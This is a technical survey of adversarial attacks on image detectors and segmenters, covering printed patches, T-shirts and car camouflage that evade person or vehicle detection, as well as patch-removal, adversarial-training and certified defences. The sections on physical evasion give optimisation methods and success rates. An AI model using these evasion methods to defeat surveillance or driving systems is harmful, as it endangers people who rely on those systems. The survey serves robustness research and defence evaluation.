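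These results probably overstate the protection, because the attacks do not seem to have been adapted to the fine-tuned detectors. Winter and colleagues used the same set of attacks as before and don't describe recomputing them for the new weights. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9% on CAA images at ε = 10, slightly higher than its 73.5% on clean images, which would be surprising if the CAA images had been designed to fool that detector. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP against EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues credit the closer match between training and test images, but a perturbation fitted to the old weights may simply transfer poorly to the new ones. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned detector could compute new perturbations, and it is unclear how much of the protection would remain.

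## Do attacks on detectors work in the physical world?

Resizing an image undid most of AFOG's effect on DETR, and a printed pattern has to withstand much more than resizing. The attacker controls only how an object in front of the camera looks, and can't set the image's pixels directly. The pattern shrinks to a few pixels at a distance, and a change of angle distorts it or turns part of it out of view. If it is on cloth, it folds. Daylight changes its brightness and contrast, and printers can't reproduce every colour. The camera then blurs and compresses the image. However, the pattern doesn't need to be faint, so the attacker can use any printable colours.

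Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tried to find out at what stage printed patterns lose their effect. They printed photographs of people, placed printed patches on them like clothes on paper dolls, and photographed the result. The patches lay flat and were printed faithfully, but they worked only slightly better than full-size posters and less well than patches in digital images. They concluded that the camera's processing, such as pixelation and compression, causes most of the loss.

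### Optimising over random transformations

The general answer is expectation over transformation. Instead of fitting the pattern to one image, the attacker fits it to the average over many random versions of the scene. Wu and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta, I}\sum_i \max\big\{S_i\big(R_\theta(I,P)\big) + 1,\; 0\big\}^2$$

P is the pattern and I is a random photograph from a training set. R makes a random change θ to the pattern, for example to its brightness or rotation, and draws it on each person in the photograph. S_i is the detector's score for candidate box i, and a positive score means "person". A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9 to the sum, one at −0.5 adds 0.25, and one at −3 adds nothing, so lowering a score that is already well below zero doesn't reduce the sum.

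Suppose one pattern lowers a candidate's score to −3 when the wearer faces the camera but leaves it at 2 when the wearer turns. Its average loss is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. A second pattern lowers the score to −0.5 in both positions, for an average loss of 0.25. The attack selects the second pattern, even though the first works better when the wearer faces the camera. The loss is also averaged over photographs, so the resulting pattern is a universal perturbation that can work on people who were not in the training set.

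### From a cardboard square to a T-shirt

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, introduced a printed patch, about 40 cm square, that hides a person who holds it in front of their body. They measured its effect by pasting it digitally onto photographs of pedestrians. YOLOv2 then found only 26% of the people it had found without the patch, compared with 87% when the square contained random noise. This patch lowered the objectness score, and a version that lowered only the score for "person" left 78% detected. They also filmed a printed patch, which seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position, but they did not count successes.

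Wu and colleagues counted how often attacks succeeded in 630 photographs of posters at 15 locations and 360 of printed clothing at ten, including controls without a pattern. An attack succeeded only if the detector drew no box for the person. Sweatshirts with a pattern made using YOLOv2 succeeded against that detector about half the time, but did not work well against other detectors.

Any patch works partly by covering the person. In digital tests, a plain grey rectangle reduced YOLOv2's average precision for people from 63.6% to 48.0%, and the optimised pattern reduced it to 10.7%. The pattern also matters, because the same poster worked poorly upside down.

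Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, focused on folds in clothing. They filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard, tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame, and fitted a smooth warp that moved each corner to its new position. They added these warps to the random transformations. They also printed a palette of 960 colours to learn how printing changed each one.

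The finished shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames at a confidence threshold of 0.7. A shirt designed without the warps did so in 37% of frames, and the patch of Thys and colleagues, printed on a shirt, in 18%. The finished shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from head-on and 4 metres from the camera, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. When the wearer sat down, its success rate was 32%.

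Wu and colleagues found the opposite, that simulating folds made their patterns weaker. They blame the difficulty of optimising over such complicated changes. Another possible reason is that they used random warps, whereas Xu and colleagues used warps measured on real cloth.

### Clothing that works from more than one side

A single patch on a shirt fails when the wearer turns, because the camera sees only part of it. Repeating the patch all over the cloth doesn't fully solve this, because the camera then sees pieces of several patches. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports digital tests of a patch by Thys and colleagues. The whole patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 35%, but random squares cut from a tiled version reduced it only to 83%.

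Their own texture is a repeating pattern whose opposite edges join. During optimisation they cut out pieces at random positions, including across the joins, so that every piece had to fool the detector by itself. Random squares from this texture reduced the detector's average precision to 36%.

A tailor made the cloth into dresses, T-shirts and skirts. Three people turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The dress succeeded in 89% of cases, the T-shirt in 77% and the skirt in 29%, compared with 9% for clothing in random colours. Success was close to 100% from the front and back. It was lower from the side, where less cloth was visible, and at greater distances.

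| Test | Detector | Setting | Size of test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, sweatshirts | YOLOv2 | Ten locations | 360 photos, all garments and controls | About 50% |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Indoors | 24 videos, indoors and outdoors | 64% |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Outdoors | Same videos | 47% |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | Indoors | Same videos | 50% |
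| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | Same videos | 42% |
| Hu and colleagues, clothing | YOLOv2 | Half indoors, half outdoors | 192 frames per garment | 74% |
| Hu and colleagues, clothing | Faster R-CNN | Half indoors, half outdoors | 192 frames per garment | 93% |

These rates are not directly comparable. If a detector reports the wearer with a confidence of 0.65, Xu and colleagues count the attack as a success because 0.65 is below their threshold. Hu and colleagues average over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the same detection counts as a third of a success. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports higher rates for another set of printed clothes against YOLOv2, at best 100% for a still wearer and 77% for a moving one.

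A per-frame success rate also overstates the protection against a camera that films continuously. If the detector had an independent 57% chance of missing the wearer in each frame, the chance of it missing them ten times in a row would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance is higher, but a system that raises an alarm after a single detection would still be hard to evade for long.

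### Camouflage for cars

Attacks on car detection usually start in a driving simulator. The software draws a car with the current pattern from many positions, and the attacker uses the detector's gradient, traced back through the drawing process, to adjust the pattern. A change that strengthens the attack from the front may weaken it from the side, so the gradients partly cancel. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, start with the viewpoint where the attack is doing worst and remove from each later gradient the part that overlaps with earlier ones. They also spread each gradient to neighbouring points on the car's surface, because a distant car covers too few pixels to update the whole pattern.

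In simulation, Liang and colleagues' camouflage reduced YOLOv3's average precision on the car from 90% to 2%. It was weakest from ground level, where average precision was 12.5%, because the uncamouflaged wheels are visible from there. They also printed the pattern on 1:24 scale models, where it worked less well than in simulation.

A pattern used against an unknown detector must work on detectors it wasn't made with, and it must still work after printing. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their pattern using four detectors, chosen because their gradients differed. They count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%.

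| Detectors | Simulated car | Printed on a 1:18 model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Transformer-based detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The attack was about ten percentage points less effective when printed, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. They don't say how many photographs the printed results are based on. Neither study tested a full-size car, and a model about 25 cm long can't reproduce the distances, reflections and dirt of a real road.

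Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together to make a flat patch. In digital tests, it lowered the mAP of SSD, a detector they had not used to make it, to 32.1%. SSD's mAP was 56.9% with a plain grey patch and 37.5% with a patch made using YOLOv5 alone and the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, so the older method already achieved much of the effect. Zhu and colleagues describe high success for printed patches in real scenes, but they show example pictures rather than success rates.

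### Finding and removing the patch

The simplest defence looks for a patch, blanks or smooths that region, and passes the result to the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences using 94 patches, 11 detectors and 94,000 digital images. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7%. The table shows the mean with each defence, the lowest result, and the result when the attacker designed the patch knowing the defence.

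| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP (%) | Lowest AP (%) | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Regions unlike normal images | 76.5 | 55.8 | More effective than on DIFFender |
| PAD | Regions that don't belong with their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | Little effect |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained detector | 75.9 | 46.9 | Weakened the defence |
| LGS | Abrupt changes in texture | 71.6 | 29.6 | Bypassed with smoother patches |
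| Ad-YOLO | Patches, using a trained detector | 63.1 | 26.6 | Weakened the defence |
| SAC | Patches, using a trained segmenter | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Regions with unusually disordered pixels | 58.9 | 19.0 | Limited effect |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal activations | 56.7 | 6.4 | Limited effect |
| DIFFender | Regions unlike normal images | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less effective than on NutNet |

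Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD relies on a large, complex model that makes gradients hard for an attacker to compute, and that DIFFender involves randomness. These are weak reasons to trust either defense, because an attacker may be able to approximate the gradient or average out the randomness. The paper's explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more convincing. Both detect properties that a patch seems to need, so a patch that hides them also becomes less effective.

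The study also reports that natural-looking patches, such as ones that resemble a dog, are hard to defend against. But those patches did little damage, so the defences had little to restore. Without a defence, average precision was still above 70% under two of them, compared with 34% under the patch of Thys and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches in 540 frames, at distances of up to 9 metres and under different lighting. The attacks weakened with distance, with the undefended detector's average precision rising from about 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera. PAD did worse than several other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. It also takes about 30 seconds per image, compared with 0.07 seconds for NutNet.

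### Training on patches

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of cleaning its input. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of perturbation to the training images. One is a small, visible patch at a random place on an object. The patch is divided into 64 squares, and only the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most damage, are kept. The other is faint noise over the whole image, which changes each pixel value by at most about 4 levels. The noise matters because adversarial clothing covers far more of a person than a patch does, and training on patches alone gave almost no protection against it.

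The tests used a Faster R-CNN detector and attacks designed for each defence. The clothing tests used computer-generated people. AdvCaT is a later clothing pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Defence | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Clothing of Hu and colleagues | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
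| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered accuracy on clean photographs of pedestrians by less than a point. Jedi held up fairly well in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, but in this test it and every other patch-removal defence failed almost completely against adversarial clothing. PBCAT's protection varied with the detector. With PBCAT, DN-DETR, a transformer-based model, reached an average precision of only 16.8% against the clothing of Hu and colleagues.

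Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printed attacks are normally weaker than digital ones. PAD's trouble with printed patches suggests that this reasoning doesn't always hold, since a defence can also make new mistakes in real scenes. Li and colleagues did their own physical test on four videos, and the PBCAT detector found the people in adversarial clothing in most frames.

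An attacker can also make a new patch against the hardened detector. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) alternated for five rounds between training YOLOv10 on patches and making new patches against it. They pasted the patches digitally onto about half the people in COCO images. When each round of training used only the latest patch, new patches lowered average precision by up to 16 points more than plain grey squares did.

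Patches from later rounds were more effective on average than first-round patches. Training on all earlier patches helped, but Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. They trained their detectors on a few finished patches, whereas PBCAT computes new perturbations throughout training, which may give broader protection.

### What a certificate promises

The defences above may fail against untried attacks. A certified defence instead proves, for a particular object in a particular image, that no attack within stated limits can succeed. One such defence, ObjectSeeker (2023), draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blanks out everything on one side of a line, and runs the detector on what remains. It repeats this for the other sides and lines, then combines the detected boxes.

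Suppose a person extends from pixel 100 to pixel 200 across the image, with a patch from 110 to 140. If ObjectSeeker blanks everything to the left of pixel 150, it removes the whole patch and leaves half the person. If the detector still finds the person, the patch's design can't affect that result. To issue a certificate, the defender checks that, for every position the patch could take, at least one mask removes the patch and still lets the detector find the person. The certificate then guarantees that no patch of the permitted size and number can hide that person from the detector, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

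The guarantee doesn't cover detections of objects that aren't there, and the box may fit the person poorly. It also doesn't apply to clothing that covers the whole body, since no mask can remove the pattern and leave enough of the person to detect. More patches mean more combinations to check, and Zheng and colleagues report that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of patches.

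In a test with one patch per scene, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32.2% to 69.2%, while NutNet raised it to 87.4%. NutNet did better against this attack but offers no guarantee against others. ObjectSeeker's 69.2% is a measured accuracy, not the share of people for whom its certificate holds.

### Use outside research

In all the physical tests described here, researchers ran detectors on their own photographs and videos. The tests show that printed adversarial patterns can fool particular detectors under these conditions, but none of the studies documents anyone using one against a working surveillance system or a car in traffic.

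## Why do segmenters need attacks of their own, and how robust are they?

An attack on a classifier has to flip only one label, while an attack on a segmenter has to flip hundreds of thousands with a single perturbation. An attack that concentrates on some of those labels can leave the rest unchanged, which makes it easy to overrate a defence. Several segmenters that seemed robust under ordinary PGD lost nearly all their accuracy when researchers attacked them for longer or with methods designed for segmentation.

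### Pixels that are already wrong

PGD on a segmenter normally uses cross-entropy averaged over the pixels, so the gradient is a sum with one term per pixel. A pixel gets more weight in this sum if its loss is more sensitive to its class scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class, so the pixels that are most wrong get the most weight. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, identify this as the reason cross-entropy works poorly for attacking segmenters.

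The table shows how strongly each of three pixels influences the perturbation under cross-entropy and four alternatives. There are two classes, and the pixels have correct-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.01, so the first two are still classified correctly and the third is misclassified.

| Loss | p = 0.9 (right) | p = 0.6 (right) | p = 0.01 (wrong) | Wrong pixel's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
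| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 66% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| SegPGD, step 11 of 20 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 40% |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.33 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.023 | 13% |

Only the proportions within a row matter, because PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient. Under cross-entropy, a pixel whose label the attacker has already flipped contributes two thirds of the gradient. If flipping the other two pixels requires the opposite change to the image, the step will usually follow the first pixel's gradient and flip neither of their labels. A classifier doesn't have this problem, since the attack is over once its only label is wrong.

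### Four ways to reweight the pixels

The simplest remedy is to mask pixels that are already misclassified, leaving them out of the loss. Dense Adversary Generation did this in 2017 with a different loss. But later steps can push a masked pixel back to the correct label. The attack then has to flip it again, and may go back and forth without making progress.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, found that full masking did not work well for this reason, and changed the weights during the attack instead. Their loss is

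$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{\text{right pixels}} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{\text{wrong pixels}} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where H and W are the image's height and width, t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In an attack of 20 steps, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the eleventh and 0.475 at the last. The attack therefore begins by working only on pixels that are still right, and ends almost as ordinary PGD, which keeps the flipped pixels from reverting. Two other schedules that also raised λ from zero towards a half worked about as well.

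SegPGD still treats a pixel as simply right or wrong. At the first step, a pixel with p = 0.51 has full weight and one with p = 0.49 has none. *CosPGD* replaces this jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the model's predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the weight is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}$$

which is 0.72 at p = 0.51 and 0.69 at p = 0.49. (The table treats this weight as fixed within each step.) Because the weight needs no right or wrong, the same attack works on continuous outputs such as optical flow. For a targeted attack, the weight becomes one minus the similarity to the target, so the attack concentrates on the places that don't match it yet.

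Croce and colleagues used a loss whose gradient fades by itself. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, by comparing each with the average of the two. Here the two distributions are the model's prediction and the correct answer. The size of its gradient on the correct class's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1+p}{p}$$

For p = 0.6 this is 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.98 = 0.118. It goes to zero as p goes to zero, so badly misclassified pixels lose their influence. It peaks at about p = 0.32, which in the two-class case is just past the point where the label flips. The attack therefore still gives some weight to pixels it has only recently flipped, which are the most likely to flip back.

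This property would ruin an attack on a classifier, because there would be almost no gradient to follow if the classifier gave the correct class a probability near zero. The small gradient does no harm once an untargeted attack has succeeded, but it makes confident wrong predictions very hard to change, which matters when a developer trains with the same loss. Croce and colleagues tried their attack losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

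The best loss seems to depend on the budget. Croce and colleagues suggest that with a large budget, most flipped pixels are far past the boundary and unlikely to revert, so the attack can safely mask them and focus on the rest. With a small budget, many pixels are close to the boundary on either side, and a loss that balances them works better. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they present it as a conjecture.

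### ALMAProx and the least change

ALMAProx, which Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed introduced in 2023, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a segmenter mislabel 99% of an image's pixels. It turns the 99% requirement into a penalty, adds it to the size of the perturbation and minimises the sum. It measures that size by the largest single change, which is not a smooth function of the perturbation, so it uses a separate "proximal" step that trims the largest changes.

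Very small perturbations can defeat an ordinary segmenter. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) shows a street scene in which ALMAProx caused 99.18% of the pixels to be misclassified while changing no pixel value by more than 0.0011 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 0.28 of a brightness level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so rounding would erase this perturbation, and a real attacker would need a somewhat larger one.

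ALMAProx does much worse against a segmenter trained to resist attacks. Croce and colleagues ran it against their own robust model on 160 images. At a budget of 32, it failed to make the model mislabel 99% of the pixels on 77% of the images, while a masked cross-entropy attack with fewer steps succeeded on all of them. On an ordinary model, the two attacks performed similarly.

### Attacking mIoU one image at a time

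An attacker may care more about mIoU than about the number of wrong pixels. But benchmarks compute mIoU from pixel counts pooled over the whole test set, so the effect of changing one image depends on the predictions for all the others, and the attacker can't optimise the attack on each image separately.

Croce and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. For class s, let N_s be the number of pixels that really belong to it, R_s the number of those that the segmenter labels correctly, and F_s the number of other pixels that it wrongly gives the class. Then

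$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{R_s}{N_s + F_s} \;\le\; \frac{R_s}{N_s}$$

The inequality holds because dropping F_s makes the denominator smaller. Averaging over K classes, and splitting each R_s into the contributions of the separate images i, gives

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\sum_{s}\frac{R_{si}}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is a sum over images, so the attacker can lower it one image at a time. Each correct pixel of class s adds 1/N_s to the sum for that class. If the test set has a million road pixels and ten thousand traffic-sign pixels, flipping one sign pixel lowers the bound as much as flipping a hundred road pixels. The attack therefore uses masked cross-entropy with each pixel's loss divided by the size of its class. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training images to avoid using information from the test set.

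The bound is close enough to the mIoU to be useful. In the earlier example of an image with 80 road pixels and 20 pedestrian pixels, a segmenter that labels half of the pedestrian as road has an mIoU of 0.69, and the bound is (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If it labels the whole pedestrian as road, the mIoU is 0.4 and the bound is 0.5. Since the mIoU cannot exceed the bound, an attack that reduces the bound to zero also reduces the mIoU to zero.

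### SEA: the worst of three attacks

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) of Croce and colleagues runs three 300-step attacks on every image, one each with the Jensen-Shannon loss, masked cross-entropy and the class-weighted version. All three use APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

Croce and colleagues noticed that an attack could get stuck at one budget even though a larger budget would have broken the model completely. SEA therefore allows twice the budget for the first 90 steps, one and a half times the budget for the next 90, and only the budget itself for the last 120. At each change, the attack clips the perturbation to the new limit and continues from there. This generally worked better than running the same number of steps at the final budget, with or without restarts.

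For pixel accuracy, SEA then keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others, and there are too many combinations to check. So SEA starts from the single attack with the lowest overall mIoU, goes through the images in random order, and switches an image to a different attack if that lowers the overall mIoU. Five to ten passes are usually enough.

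Croce and colleagues tested the attacks on their own robust model, a UPerNet segmenter with a ConvNeXt backbone. It labels 92.7% of pixels correctly on clean VOC images. Each table cell gives pixel accuracy and mIoU after the attack, in per cent.

| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
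| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Class-weighted masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

With a budget of 12, SegPGD reduced the model's pixel accuracy to 45.3%, while SEA reduced it to 28.1%, so an evaluator who used only SegPGD would have overestimated the model's robustness. As expected from its derivation, the class-weighted loss leaves more pixels correct than plain masking but lowers the mIoU further.

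The choice of attack hardly matters at a budget of 4, which the model was trained against. SegPGD and SEA agree to within 0.1 points there, and the large gap appears only at three times that budget. The comparison also changes both the loss and the optimisation method. Croce and colleagues had to reimplement SegPGD and CosPGD because their code was not public, and they ran both with ordinary PGD at a fixed budget. They ran their own losses with a better optimiser and the shrinking limit, which may explain some of the advantage.

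All three attacks in SEA use gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of a model whose gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues would like to add a strong black-box attack but left that to future work.

### A defence that fell step by step

DDC-AT (2021) was the first serious attempt to train robust segmenters. It trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, adding branches to the network during training and sorting pixels between them. The resulting models were almost as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images and appeared to withstand attack.

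That apparent robustness depended on short attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* repeats older figures for a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT on VOC and attacked with a budget of 8. Its mIoU was 25.4% after ten steps of SegPGD and 23.0% after ten steps of CosPGD. When Croce and colleagues ran the same attacks for 300 steps, the mIoU of a DDC-AT PSPNet fell to 1.3% and 3.2% respectively. SEA reduced it to zero. Even with a budget of 2, SEA left only 0.2% of pixels correctly classified.

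The attacks also rank differently in the two results. CosPGD did slightly more damage than SegPGD in ten steps but less in 300. *CosPGD* claims a strong attack in relatively few steps, which is compatible with both results.

In 2022, Gu and colleagues warned that a hundred attack steps could reduce an adversarially trained PSPNet's score on Cityscapes to nearly zero. Halmosi and Jelasity later used a different attack to show that adversarially trained segmenters were still vulnerable. They changed the image until the features that the backbone passes to the rest of the network pointed in the same direction as a random vector. In a space with so many dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the original features, so the attack destroys most of the information in them. Combined with the usual loss on the output, this attack broke the DDC-AT model. They concluded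 that DDC-AT had only made the gradients harder to follow, without removing the vulnerability.

### Training on half-clean data

For their own defence, Gu and colleagues trained models on batches in which half the images were clean and half were attacked with SegPGD. They reported better robustness than with DDC-AT. Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 robust models with ten attacks, keeping the most successful result for each image. The attacks included ALMAProx, two versions of Dense Adversary Generation, a version of SEA with four losses, and two new attacks that use the Adam optimiser. Gu and colleagues had not released their trained models, so Halmosi and colleagues retrained them with the original code.

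The table shows the mIoU of PSPNet models in per cent, with a budget of 8.

| Training attack | Share of attacked images | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 68.9 | 0.00 | 66.3 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 67.5 | 0.00 | 63.9 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 50% | 66.7 | 0.06 | 61.9 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD | 50% | 51.6 | 0.02 | 59.7 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 100% | 24.3 | 5.37 | 32.7 | 16.37 |
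| SegPGD | 100% | 23.3 | 5.88 | 31.2 | 20.29 |

The accuracy of every model trained on an even mix of clean and attacked images fell to almost zero under attack. Training only on attacked images gave some protection, but the models lost half or more of their accuracy on clean images. Image classifiers also usually lose accuracy when they are made robust. Defences that seemed to avoid this loss had not made the models robust.

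Pixel accuracy on VOC overstates robustness because 74% of the pixels in the test images are background. Under attack, the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images labels 46% of all pixels correctly, but only 9% of the pixels that belong to objects. On clean images its accuracy is 79%, five points above what a model would get by labelling everything as background.

No single attack was best everywhere. On a DeepLabv3 model trained on Cityscapes with the DDC-AT defence, the strongest attack reduced mIoU, averaged over images, to 0.64%, and the ten attacks together reduced it to 0.02%. Dense Adversary Generation with a small step reduced it only from 49.6% to 45.3%, so an evaluator who relied on that attack alone would have judged the defence successful.

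One of the new attacks uses ordinary cross-entropy, including on pixels the model already misclassifies, but takes 200 steps with Adam, which adapts the step size for each input value. On the DeepLabv3 trained only on SegPGD images, it was the strongest of the ten attacks, leaving 23.1% against 25.1% for the best of the SEA losses. A good optimiser with enough steps can partly make up for the effort cross-entropy wastes on pixels that are already wrong.

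### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues also trained only on attacked images, yet their models kept most of their clean accuracy. The main difference is that their method, PIR-AT, starts with a backbone that has already been through adversarial training as a classifier. Developers usually start with a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then train the whole segmenter.

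Adversarial training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs another pass through the network. The cost column below shows this factor multiplied by the number of epochs (passes through the training data). All the models are UPerNets with the smaller "tiny" ConvNeXt backbone, and the last three columns give mIoU on VOC in per cent, measured with SEA.

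| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

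The first row shows that training only on attacked images is not enough. With two attack steps and an ordinary start, the model learned no robustness in 50 epochs, although Croce and colleagues note that this much training is sufficient for an ImageNet classifier. A robust start makes the same training work. It does not seem to increase the maximum robustness much, because an ordinary start reaches about the same level with six times as many epochs. A robust start saves computation for anyone who can download a robust classifier, but the cost column leaves out the training of that classifier.

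Results were much weaker on ADE20K, which has 150 classes and a background class. The same kind of model had an mIoU of 31.7% on clean images, compared with 41.1% after ordinary training. Its mIoU fell to 17.2% with a budget of 4 and 4.9% with a budget of 8. Croce and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, these are the first robust models for ADE20K.

### Large birds and small birds

Halmosi and colleagues tested two of these models under the name SEA-AT, although the models were trained with ordinary PGD. With a budget of 8, the ten attacks reduced the tiny-backbone version to 32.8% mIoU. Croce and colleagues had measured 34.6% with SEA, so by mIoU, the usual measure, their estimate was close to the new result, even though the two groups prepared the images differently.

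The picture changes with the way of averaging. For class c in image n, let I_cn be the intersection and U_cn the union, both in pixels. With N images and C classes, the usual pooled mIoU is

$$\text{mIoU by class} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_n I_{cn}}{\sum_n U_{cn}}$$

The alternative computes the IoU within each image first and then averages:

$$\text{mIoU by image} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{I_{cn}}{U_{cn}}\Big)$$

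A segmenter's measured robustness can depend on how IoU is averaged. For example, an attack might erase a bird that fills 100 pixels in one photograph from the segmenter's output, but leave a bird that fills 10,000 pixels in another untouched. Averaging by class pools the pixels from both photographs, so the IoU for birds is 10,000/10,100, or 99%. Averaging by image scores each photograph separately, so the result is (1 + 0)/2, or 50%.

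On clean images, the tiny SEA-AT model scores about the same whether averaged by class (72.1%) or by image (74.1%). Under attack, it keeps 32.8% by class but only 13.2% by image. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example masks, small birds vanish while a large one mostly remains. The PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images keeps 13.3% by image, slightly more than the SEA-AT model, even though its class average is 5.9%.

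The class average depends mostly on how much of the area a model gets right, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much forest a region has lost. Averaging by image gives more weight to doing acceptably on every picture, including those whose only object is small, so it is a better fit when that object is a distant pedestrian. Neither average directly measures whether an attack makes individual objects disappear from the segmentation. If a large and a small bird appear in the same picture, their pixels count towards one IoU, so losing the small bird barely changes either average.

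### Ordinary segmenters

Most segmenters in use have had no adversarial training. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested 76 trained segmenters, from the early UNet to recent transformer-based models, with 20 steps each of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8, almost all failed completely. Accuracy on clean images has risen steadily, but resistance to these attacks has not.

The models, especially large versions of SegFormer and InternImage, did better against ℓ2 attacks, but this may be mostly because the attacks were weak. Twenty ℓ2 steps of length 0.1 can move an image a distance of at most 2, whereas changing every value of a 512 by 512 colour image by 8 levels moves it about 28 on the same scale.

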